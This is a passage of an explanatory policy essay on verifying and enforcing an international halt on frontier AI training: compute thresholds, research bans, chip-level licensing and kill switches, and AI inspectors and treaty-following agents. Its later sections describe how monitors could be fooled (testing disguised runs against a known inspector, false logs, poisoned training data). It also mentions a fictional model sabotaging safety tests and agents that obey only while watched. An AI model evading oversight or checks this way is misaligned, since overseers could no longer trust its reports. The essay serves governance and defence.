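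As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A country doing so would have to announce its purpose and the conditions under which it would stop, and could not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters. Members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

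Past enforcement of this kind has had mixed results. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The procedure is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because inspections would need the council's unanimous approval and each could veto an inspection of itself. Each country's intelligence services would also be watching the other country, and the draft would let either take protective action without waiting for the council, though that could mean bombing a nuclear power.

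### Why a fixed threshold wears away

Suppose that a given level of ability takes C FLOP today, and that better methods divide this figure by r every year. The time until it falls to a limit L is

t = ln(C/L) / ln(r)

Scher and colleagues use the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier. At that rate, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years, and anyone could then do it without breaking the 10²⁴ limit. A newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability and estimates an improvement of about sixfold a year, which would shorten the wait to 2.6 years. By either estimate, the draft's limit has already become several times looser in practice since its publication.

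The starting figure of 10²⁶ is realistic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. The strongest may have taken more, and a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) guesses that one took about 3 × 10²⁶. Starting from that figure would add a year at the threefold rate and about seven months at the sixfold rate. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators use a threshold of 10²⁵ because 10²⁶ could miss capable models.

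One remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. The draft allows this, and in an emergency the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days. Governments could also replace compute with a measure closer to ability. Kaplan discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. This measure leaves out the second stage, in which the model learns skills such as writing code. Neither remedy helps with a model that inspectors do not know about.

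The most important limit is therefore the size of the largest cluster someone could hide. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year, so a secret project would need about 6,400 of them to do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The table shows how many H100s it would need for the same result as methods improved.

| Years from now | H100s needed, if methods improve threefold a year | H100s needed, if methods improve sixfold a year |
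|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 710 | 180 |
| 3 | 240 | 30 |
| 4 | 79 | 5 |
| 5 | 26 | 1 |

At the threefold rate, the project would need fewer than 100 chips after just under four years, and only the 16 that anyone could keep undeclared after about five and a half years. At the sixfold rate, it would reach those points after 2.3 and 3.3 years. Chips can also do lower-precision arithmetic about twice as fast, which would bring all these dates forward by five to eight months.

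Matching today's best models may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how much more compute a dangerous system would take. Even if it would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, a hundredfold margin, the world would have only a further 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate.

A better objection to the table is that past progress came from thousands of researchers with enormous clusters, and a ban on large training runs would slow them down. The gains from some of the most important improvements also depend on scale, so a method that works well in a giant data centre might help a small hidden project less.

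But AI is now speeding up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping to develop them. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

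### A ban on some research

Scher and colleagues accept that chip controls alone could not last, so they would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The ban would extend to work on better AI chips and on training AI across many small sites. Member countries could not fund, publish or teach the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal, and the technical body would decide borderline cases.

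Ideas are much harder to detect than data centres. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that might help, and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowers could report anonymously and receive money, and countries could offer them and their families asylum. The American securities regulator already gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

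Few people have the necessary skills, which makes the task more manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher thinks the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors inside former AI laboratories. The American nuclear regulator has similarly kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994.

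Inspectors might catch the results of secret research even if they never found the researchers. Someone who discovered a better training method on a few hidden chips would probably want to use it on a large cluster, where inspectors would review the code for any substantial training run. An unfamiliar technique in that code would reveal the secret research. This check would fail once a new method was good enough to train a frontier model on the hidden chips alone.

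The law itself would also deter most people from doing this research. Scher guesses that criminalizing it would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by about 10% a year instead of by two-thirds, and the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take 42 years instead of 4.2. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because people in a crowded field duplicate a lot of one another's work, and a tenth of the researchers might still make far more than a tenth of the discoveries.

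### Objections to the research ban

A ban that extends to teaching and publishing would seriously restrict scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but point out that governments already do it. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists. Scientists sometimes restrict themselves too, as when biologists at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed not to carry out certain genetic experiments.

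These precedents are weaker than they look. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court decided whether the secrecy law was constitutional. The question is still open, as Scher conceded in the 2025 talk. Cheaper ways to train AI also have far more peaceful uses than bomb designs do.

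Scher and colleagues reply more convincingly that allowing the research would eventually restrict freedom more than banning it would. If methods kept improving, authorities would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and finally ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This argument gives a reason to accept the ban only to people who already believe that the world must stop frontier training. It also does not remove the danger that governments would use interviews, searches and monitoring software against their political opponents. Scher acknowledges that danger and notes that some measures, such as protecting whistleblowers, carry little risk of abuse.

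Governments might also cheat. Before the inspectors arrived, the United States or China could move some chips and a few of its best scientists to a secret site. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban. The reply is that even a secret project needs builders, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might talk, especially if they feared the project could kill them too. Inspections at short notice are less reassuring, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its long-standing right to demand one.

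Research that needs very little compute might escape every check. Peter Barnett, one of Scher's colleagues, found that about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number that anyone could own without declaring them. Scher replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious researchers would need bigger, more visible clusters.

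This probably holds for routine progress, but rare leaps are more dangerous. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, which is nearly two years of progress at a rate of threefold a year. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute than current methods, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if someone developed one.

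The research ban was easier to defend when only people could do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing the field much on their own, but METR's findings suggest that this has changed. A secret project with a capable enough model would need chips but hardly any scientists, and inspectors could not interview every copy of the model or rely on one to report its owner. Scher suggests allowing chips to run only approved models that could not carry out banned research. But this would work only on chips that inspectors had already found, and nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

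### Whether the hazard would fall or rise

Under chip limits alone, the hazard might fall for the first year or two as inspectors found more of the undeclared clusters. Hidden chips would also wear out, typically within a few years, and would be hard to replace. But better methods would more than make up for the losses. Even if a secret project lost half its chips every year, a threefold annual improvement in methods would let it do the equivalent of 50% more training each year. The hazard would therefore soon start to rise. If it began at 2% and grew by half every year, the arrangement would have only a 6% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 82% if it stayed at 2%.

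Adding research limits could reverse this. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of the threefold rate, and a secret project lost a quarter of its chips each year, its effective computing power would shrink by about 16% a year. The arrangement would then reinforce itself. This is the best case for the draft agreement, and it depends on keeping new chips out of secret projects and stopping AI systems from doing the banned research. Keeping new chips out looks achievable while so few factories make them. Stopping AI systems from doing the research is already doubtful, because people have downloaded capable models that can't be taken back.

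Even in the best case, the risk of the agreement failing would probably not fall to zero, because a lone researcher might always discover a method that needs hardly any compute. The agreement therefore could not last forever, but the risk might still be tolerable for a halt meant to last decades. If the only remaining risk were a 0.1% chance each year of such a discovery, the agreement would have about a 5% chance of failing within fifty years.

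## Could the chips themselves enforce the rules?

Inspectors can't watch every chip all the time, so hardware-enabled mechanisms would build some of the monitoring and enforcement into the chips themselves. The simplest mechanisms report where a chip is, and Nvidia has already decided to require some of its customers to use one. The most ambitious, which nobody has yet built in full, would stop a chip from doing forbidden work even if its owner and the local government both wanted it done.

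### From location checks to programmable rules

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key (a secret number stored inside it) and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a company declares that a chip is in Singapore, its reply to a server there should arrive within a few milliseconds, whereas the round trip to Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key and give it to another machine in Singapore, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats protecting the key as the main security problem.

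A chip could also sign reports on its work, including which program it ran and how many operations it performed. Inspectors would compare the work a data centre reported with the most its chips could have done, to see whether the difference was large enough for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing the reports by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they call this "a tall order".

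Location checks and reports can reveal a violation but can't stop it. An expiring licence could stop it, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody found it. A longer licence would give the owner more time to do damage first. If a government seized a data centre with 100,000 H100s just after a weekly renewal, the chips, running at half speed, could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before they stopped, which is thirty times the limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Daily licences would cut this to about 4 × 10²⁴, but then a one-day fault in the renewal service would shut down everyone's lawful work.

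The slow connections described earlier would let chips run finished models but not train large new ones together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. If the outside connection carried one megabyte per second, the group could still send out more than 100,000 words a second. But a full training update for a model with 100 billion weights is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days to send, and a large training run needs many thousands of updates.

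The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves. At half speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to check them regularly.

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which would combine these functions and allow the parties to change the rules later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a version in which a small supervisor processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer on the AI chip beside it. The supervisor could count operations, limit the size of a training dataset, or check a model's design. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building the mechanism into new chips and adding it to existing ones. One option repurposes the network interface controller, through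 which a chip exchanges data with the rest of its cluster.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends developing licences and limits on linking chips in the meantime, because they could reduce the risk sooner and could later become parts of a FlexHEG.

### How a chip would apply a rule

Suppose an agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company owns a cluster of 1,000 H100s in FlexHEG enclosures. At half its peak speed, the cluster would reach the limit in about 23 days.

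Before the chips leave the factory, the manufacturer gives each supervisor processor its own private key, along with the public keys of the bodies that will set the rules. A public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The bodies send out the rule as a signed file with the limit, a version number and an expiry date. If anyone has altered the file, the signatures don't match and the processor rejects it. The processor also rejects any file older than the one it has, so that the company can't go back to a looser rule.

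Next, the company submits its training program. The processor confirms that this is the program the company declared and counts the operations as it runs. A single chip can't measure the size of the whole run, so the processors exchange signed totals and block fast connections to any chip that doesn't provide one. The count also has to stay with the model, or the company could evade the limit by saving the half-trained model every three weeks and reloading it with the counter at zero.

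When the total reaches 10²⁴, the processors cut the connections and the run stops. The run would also stop if the licence lapsed first, either because the company failed an inspection or because the signing bodies stopped issuing licences. If someone opens the casing, sensors make the processor erase its private key, so it can no longer prove its identity or join a cluster. In some designs, the enclosure would also destroy the chip.

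The difficult part is recognising forbidden work. A company might present a training run as a weather simulation, or split it into jobs that look unrelated. Scher and Thiergart count this among the core difficulties of verification, because the owner will be trying to mislead the mechanism. A strict rule could allow only programs from an approved list, but then somebody would have to approve every new use.

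### Who would hold the keys

Anyone who can withhold a chip's licence can switch the chip off. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a way to divide that power in his essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous and people needed more time to prepare. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that kept it running only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

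In Buterin's design, the same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could keep one country's chips running without keeping everyone's running. This would prevent the signing bodies from favouring their friends. It would also make the scheme useless for enforcing a monopoly, because the bodies could not switch off a violator's chips and leave the consortium's on. An exclusive consortium would need separate licences for each owner, which would restore the power to discriminate.

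The table compares Buterin's version, which requires all three signatures, with a majority rule. The last row assumes that each body independently fails to sign in one week out of a thousand, perhaps because of a technical fault or a strike.

| | All three must sign | Any two must sign |
|---|---|---|
| One body refuses | All covered chips stop within a week | The chips keep running |
| Two bodies refuse | All covered chips stop within a week | All covered chips stop within a week |
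| Bodies needed to stop the chips | 1 | 2 |
| Bodies needed to keep them running | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of an accidental stop each year | 14% | 0.016% |

If the chips need signatures from k of n bodies to keep running, any n − k + 1 of those bodies can stop them by refusing to sign. Requiring every signature makes sense for an emergency brake, where the worst mistake would be to carry on. But businesses and hospitals increasingly depend on AI, so one body could threaten to shut it down to win an unrelated argument. After the first accidental stop, governments would probably demand a looser rule. If two of three signatures were enough, one body couldn't blackmail the others, but it also couldn't stop a dangerous training run that the other two wanted to continue.

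The chips would also need a way to replace a signing body that had closed or permanently refused to sign. Whoever controlled the replacement procedure would ultimately control the chips, so the procedure would need safeguards at least as strong as the weekly signatures.

### Protecting a chip from its owner

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. A hardware-enabled mechanism has to resist the owner, who has the chip in hand, can spend years on an attack and can practise on spare chips. No real device is impossible to alter, though proposals often describe the enclosures as tamper-proof. A tamper-resistant device is hard and expensive to alter. A tamper-evident one might be easy to open, but opening it leaves marks that an inspector can see. Erasing the keys, as described above, is a tamper response, which works only if the sensors detect the attack.

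A good tamper-resistant casing might stop smugglers, but a treaty has to hold against governments. Scher and Thiergart warn that the security features of existing AI chips, which can keep a program's data secret from other users, may not withstand a well-resourced state. In November 2024, they judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they studied would need years of research and development. The most encouraging exception was a version of FlexHEG that they thought engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips.

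The fullest survey of these methods is more hopeful about the end result than about the present. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and considered how states could oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance:

- security features inside the chips
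- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, and think each method could eventually verify compliance by itself. But they expect that states could get around the three technical methods until those methods improve substantially. The three methods that rely on people would need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its accomplices carefully.

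Even location checks have limits. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that regulators could introduce them at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but the researchers think people have paid too little attention to their shortcomings. They recommend combining the checks with physical inspections and making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner.

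Inspections can make up for a lot of immature technology. An inspector who can count the chips and look for damage to the casings needs only tamper evidence, which is much easier to achieve than tamper resistance. Nor does anyone have to look at every chip. If a fraction f of the chips show signs of tampering and inspectors examine n at random, the chance that they find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

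Suppose the world has a million declared chips and a cheating country alters 6,400 of them, roughly the number of H100s it would need to do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip after examining about 470 chips. If better training methods reduced the number of chips the country needed to 240, inspectors would have to examine about 12,500. This assumes that inspectors can choose any chip in any country, which is access that governments have been reluctant to give.

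### Backdoors and kill switches

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security. Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors that would allow remote access or control (Taipei Times, 2025). At almost the same time, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, confirmed that the US government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to make them easier to locate.

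Nvidia also rejected the American proposals that had helped to raise China's suspicions. It said in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such features would give hackers a way in and create other vulnerabilities.

This argument is strong against a secret switch controlled by one government, but weaker against a mechanism with a published design that needs several governments' signatures. Baker and colleagues suggest developing ways to scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design, so that buyers would not have to trust the manufacturer. They also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. But a flaw in a shared, public switch could let an attacker turn off a large part of the world's computing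 power. Location checks avoid most of this danger because they don't need the ability to turn anything off.

American policy has moved towards location checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to track exported chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a cosponsor, concentrates on tracking. It would let the government choose among methods such as inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). None of these methods would disable a chip.

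The industry has given conflicting answers about whether this is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it, though they never put this in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. It also complains that trade associations want the technology proven on a global scale before anyone may require it.

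Nvidia's actions since then support Foster's account. In December 2025 it launched software that shows data-centre customers where their chips are but has no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud-computing companies outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It relies partly on the timing of communications, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* explains. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing its chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

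Congress is close to making tracking compulsory. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new tracking requirements for businesses (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on the bill within days.

The requirements may be weaker than they sound. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this version describes inspections only as "periodic". Owners who knew when inspectors were coming could move smuggled chips beforehand.

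China has not accepted this as a neutral safety measure. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The techniques would be useful for an international agreement, but China is first encountering them in an American effort to deny it chips.

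### How the controls would age

A permanent regime would need restrictions that outlast the organisation enforcing them, and expiring licences have this property. If an organisation that issues weekly licences collapses, the chips stop working within a week, whereas the collapse of an ordinary treaty organisation ends inspections and leaves everyone free to start training. States would therefore have a reason to keep the licensing organisation going even if they disliked it, but also to learn in advance how to defeat the mechanism in case someone used it against them.

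Chips that already exist would not have this protection. Owners of declared chips could add supervisor processors, but chips that inspectors haven't found would go without them. The lower estimate by Scher and colleagues is that smugglers have brought 100,000 H100s into China. If half of the surviving chips failed every three years, 12,500 would still work after nine years, almost twice the number needed to do 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. By then, better methods might have made each one far more useful.

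The controlled chips would age too. Sensors that guard against tampering need power even when the chip is unplugged, and batteries run down. Designers would have to decide whether a chip keeps running when a sensor fails, which lets an owner wait for the protection to wear out, or destroys itself, which makes accidents expensive. With a million chips and one false alarm per thousand chips each year, owners would lose 1,000 chips annually, worth about $31 million at the 2025 price of an H100. They would probably press for less sensitive alarms, which would make tampering easier.

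Firmware, the basic software built into a device, creates a similar problem. Attackers will find flaws in it over the decades, so the supervisor processors will need updates to fix them. But an update could also remove every restriction, so the processors would be only as trustworthy as the people who sign the updates. Requiring several bodies to sign would help, but if all of them had to sign, any one could block an urgent repair, and might do so if its own government was using the flaw.

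The approach also depends on the small number of companies that design and make AI chips, which allows a rule about chip design to reach almost every new one. But this concentration gives the countries where those companies operate far more influence over the mechanism than anyone else. China, for example, has good reason to worry about a mechanism designed in California under American law. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for controls inside chips.

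China also has an alternative, because its companies make their own AI chips. Every restriction on American chips gives Chinese customers another reason to buy domestic ones, even if they are slower. The defence bill tries to slow this shift by pressing American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. That may delay a rival industry, but it also makes China more determined to build one. Once large factories outside the agreement were producing capable chips, controls built into other chips would restrain only the countries that had accepted them. For the controls to become stronger over time, China would have to put them in its own chips too, and it would probably do so only if it had helped design the mechanism and held some of the keys.

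## Could AI systems monitor and enforce compliance?

A chip can count its operations, but it can't easily detect when a program described as a weather simulation is really training a frontier model. Human experts often can, but there will never be enough of them to review every program in every data centre. AI monitors could do much of this review, and some proposals would give them a much larger role.

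The proposals differ mainly in how much power they give AI. In the most modest, AI would sort evidence for human inspectors, who would make every decision. In a more ambitious version, governments would build their own AI agents to refuse orders that breach an agreement. The most extreme proposals would let an AI enforce the rules itself, with control over chips, robots or weapons. A person can overrule an inspector's AI assistant if it makes a mistake, but there may be nobody left who can overrule an AI with an army.

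### What AI might do better than people

A model can read code and logs around the clock without getting bored or taking bribes. Once it is trained, thousands of copies can work at once for little more than the cost of running the chips.

An AI system might also be able to inspect a rival's work without giving away secrets. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, sceptics of a slowdown argue that countries would refuse any verification that might leak sensitive information. A human inspector can't forget a rival's code after reading it, but the host country can delete a model as soon as it has answered. If the model can give only one of two answers, each inspection reveals at most one bit of information. Ten thousand inspections would then reveal at most 1,250 bytes, or about 200 words of English. The answers to well-chosen questions could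 still be valuable, so the host would have to approve the questions too.

AI might also make promises more credible. A country that gives up building frontier AI may be promised a share of the benefits in return, but as *Treaty-Following AI* points out, it has reason to fear that the leading country will break the promise once the gap between them has grown. The leading country could build its AI agents to hand over the share even if later officials ordered them not to. This would work only if those officials couldn't replace the agents. A government that controls its own data centres can usually replace them, unless its chips are built to run nothing else.

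### Sorting evidence for inspectors

Many AI companies already monitor how customers use their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons. But If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* (2025), part of the notes to a draft treaty, says it is unclear how comprehensive this monitoring is, or whether it would become less reliable as models improved. It also warns that monitoring will become harder the longer AI advances before a treaty takes effect.

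Even an accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms, because violations would be rare. Suppose the world's declared data centres run a million large jobs a year, of which ten are forbidden. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful jobs would flag nine forbidden jobs and about 10,000 lawful ones. Inspectors would have to examine about 1,100 flagged jobs for each violation they found. This is far less work than examining all million jobs, but it is still a lot, and every false alarm exposes lawful business to a human inspector.

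Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about twelve cases to review per violation. A second monitor could help, but only if it made different mistakes from the first, and copies of the same model tend to make the same ones.

These figures also assume that violators don't adapt, which a government running a secret project certainly would.

### An inspector built by two rivals

Suppose American and Chinese engineers agree to build an inspector model together to enforce a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. It will read the programs and chip logs at data centres in both countries. Its only outputs will be "clear" and "ask a human", so it won't be able to accuse anyone or shut anything down.

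The engineers start by writing down the rule and several thousand example cases, including training runs disguised as something else, and agree on the right answer to each. They choose a small existing model that both countries can download and study, because neither would trust a model the other had built in secret. Each team can veto the other's training data, because a government could plant harmful behaviour by corrupting it. Such attacks have worked even when only a small share of a very large dataset was corrupted.

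The teams then train the inspector at a neutral site and save a copy of it at regular intervals. Each team takes some of the copies home and repeats the next stretch of training on its own chips. If its results match the originals, apart from small rounding differences, the team can be fairly sure that nobody interfered.

Next, each team tests the inspector on disguised violations that the other team hasn't seen. If the inspector catches all 3,000 violations in a test, the team can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than one in a thousand of the same kind. The test gives much less assurance about kinds of violations that nobody thought to include.

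Finally, both teams record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and install copies at the data centres. The table shows what each country would need to be able to verify at a Chinese site. At an American site, their roles would be reversed.

| | What the United States must verify | What China must verify |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The site is running the agreed weights, not a more lenient copy | The agreed weights contain no hidden American instructions |
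| What it reads | The logs are complete and really come from the chips | The inspector sees only the records China agreed to show |
| What it reports | Nobody has changed the answer | The answer contains nothing but the permitted word or phrase |
| What happens next | Human inspectors can visit after "ask a human" | The visit covers only the flagged job |

The logs are the weakest point, because even an honest AI inspector will clear a forbidden training run if the logs it reads are false. The United States would therefore still need chips that sign their own records or people at the site. The inspector also cannot check a data centre where nobody has installed it.

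There is also a conflict between being able to check the inspector and being able to rely on it. Both governments need its weights to make sure it is honest, but with the weights, either could rehearse cheating in private. If the inspector catches a fraction d of disguised runs, and a government tries k independent disguises, the chance that at least one gets through is

P = 1 − dᵏ

If the detection rate were 90%, a government that tested 22 disguises would have a 90% chance of finding one that worked, which it could then use in the real data centre. Raising the detection rate to 99% would only increase the number of disguises needed to about 230. Keeping the weights secret from both governments would prevent this testing, but then neither could check the model. A better remedy is for human inspectors to also examine some jobs at random, including ones the AI inspector has cleared.

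*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a scene in which such checks fail. American diplomats tell China that its leading model is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. The Americans then provide a set of tests, which the Chinese have older models build and run, and the model passes. The Americans ask whether the model, which has been running security at the data centres, sabotaged the tests, and the talks make no progress. Real governments would face the same difficulty, because test results reassure only those who trust the people and machines that produced them. Governments would be more likely to agree on an inspector before they let AI systems run their security.

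### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments are likely to use AI agents for planning, trade, intelligence and military work, and any of those agents could break an agreement. One proposal to prevent this is law-following AI, which O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define as AI that refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They think the case is strongest for agents that work for governments. Immunity and pardons make it hard to punish officials who break the law, and an AI agent doesn't fear prison or disgrace.

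In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi apply the same idea to treaties. They worry that agents without this constraint could be "henchmen", so loyal that they would break a treaty whenever it seemed to help their government, even without an order. Henchmen would not refuse such work or leak it to the press, as human officials sometimes do. Other countries could not tell whether the government had ordered the violation, so even a government that intended to comply would struggle to prove it.

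Suppose an official asks an agent to arrange a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP across four data centres, so that each uses 0.75 × 10²⁴ and stays below the limit. A treaty-following agent would first look for the relevant rule. If it was unclear from the treaty whether linked runs count as one, the agent would compare possible readings and check whether a tribunal had ruled on a similar case. It would then estimate the chance that the plan breached the treaty. If that chance exceeded the risk the parties had agreed to accept, it would refuse and perhaps suggest a smaller run.

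#### Who interprets the treaty

One option is for the agents to use the ordinary rules of international law. Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must read a treaty's words in their ordinary meaning, in context, and in light of its purpose. In the example, splitting the run would clearly defeat the purpose of the limit. But interpreters must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty, and a government could flood the internet with false evidence of that. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Agents that consulted only authenticated records would be less vulnerable.

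A harder problem to solve is that governments want lawyers who favour their side, and would probably want the same from their AI agents. If the treaty had several defensible readings, American and Chinese agents might each choose the one that suited their own government and end up following different rules.

The alternative is a special tribunal whose rulings all the agents would have to follow. It could decide hypothetical cases, such as the split training run, to build up a body of decisions for agents to apply to new situations. This would keep the final say with people. It would also make the tribunal extremely powerful, because one ruling could change the behaviour of every government's agents at once. The parties might leave the treaty if the rulings strayed too far from what they had intended.

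Legal skill is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2025, AI-written arguments entered anonymously in a leading international student competition scored from average to superior, with some close to perfect. The judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation, however. It is harder to know how a model reached its conclusion. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which models explained the correct way to identify a rule of international law but had not used it themselves. They suggest that the parties might accept agents that reliably reached acceptable answers, just as people accept judges whose minds they can't read. But people know much more about how human judges think than about how AI systems do.

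#### Checking the other side's agents

Each government would have to show that its agents were treaty-following and remained so. Inspectors could compare an agent's weights with an approved version, or measure a data centre's power use to look for computation missing from the agent's records. All agents might also have to connect regularly to a certified server, which would audit a random sample of their legal judgments.

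A government could get around these checks by running other agents in a hidden data centre, or by having a supposedly private company run them. Developers also replace their models often, and inspectors would have to approve every new version. Treaty-following agents would therefore reduce the need to watch officials, but computers would still need monitoring.

If inspectors can examine an agent this closely, they could simply check whether it is doing anything forbidden. The argument for examining its design is that a single inspection could cover millions of later decisions, most of which the government would want to keep secret. But this assumes the agent will behave in use as it did in the inspection. Maas and Olasunkanmi accepted that some agents might obey only while someone was watching, and considered existing agents too unreliable for their scheme.

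AI agents that never broke a rule could also cause problems. O'Keefe and colleagues note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Legislators write many rules assuming that officials will use some discretion. A badly worded limit in an AI treaty might stop thousands of medical projects at once, before anyone could ask for an exception.

### AI with enforcement powers of its own

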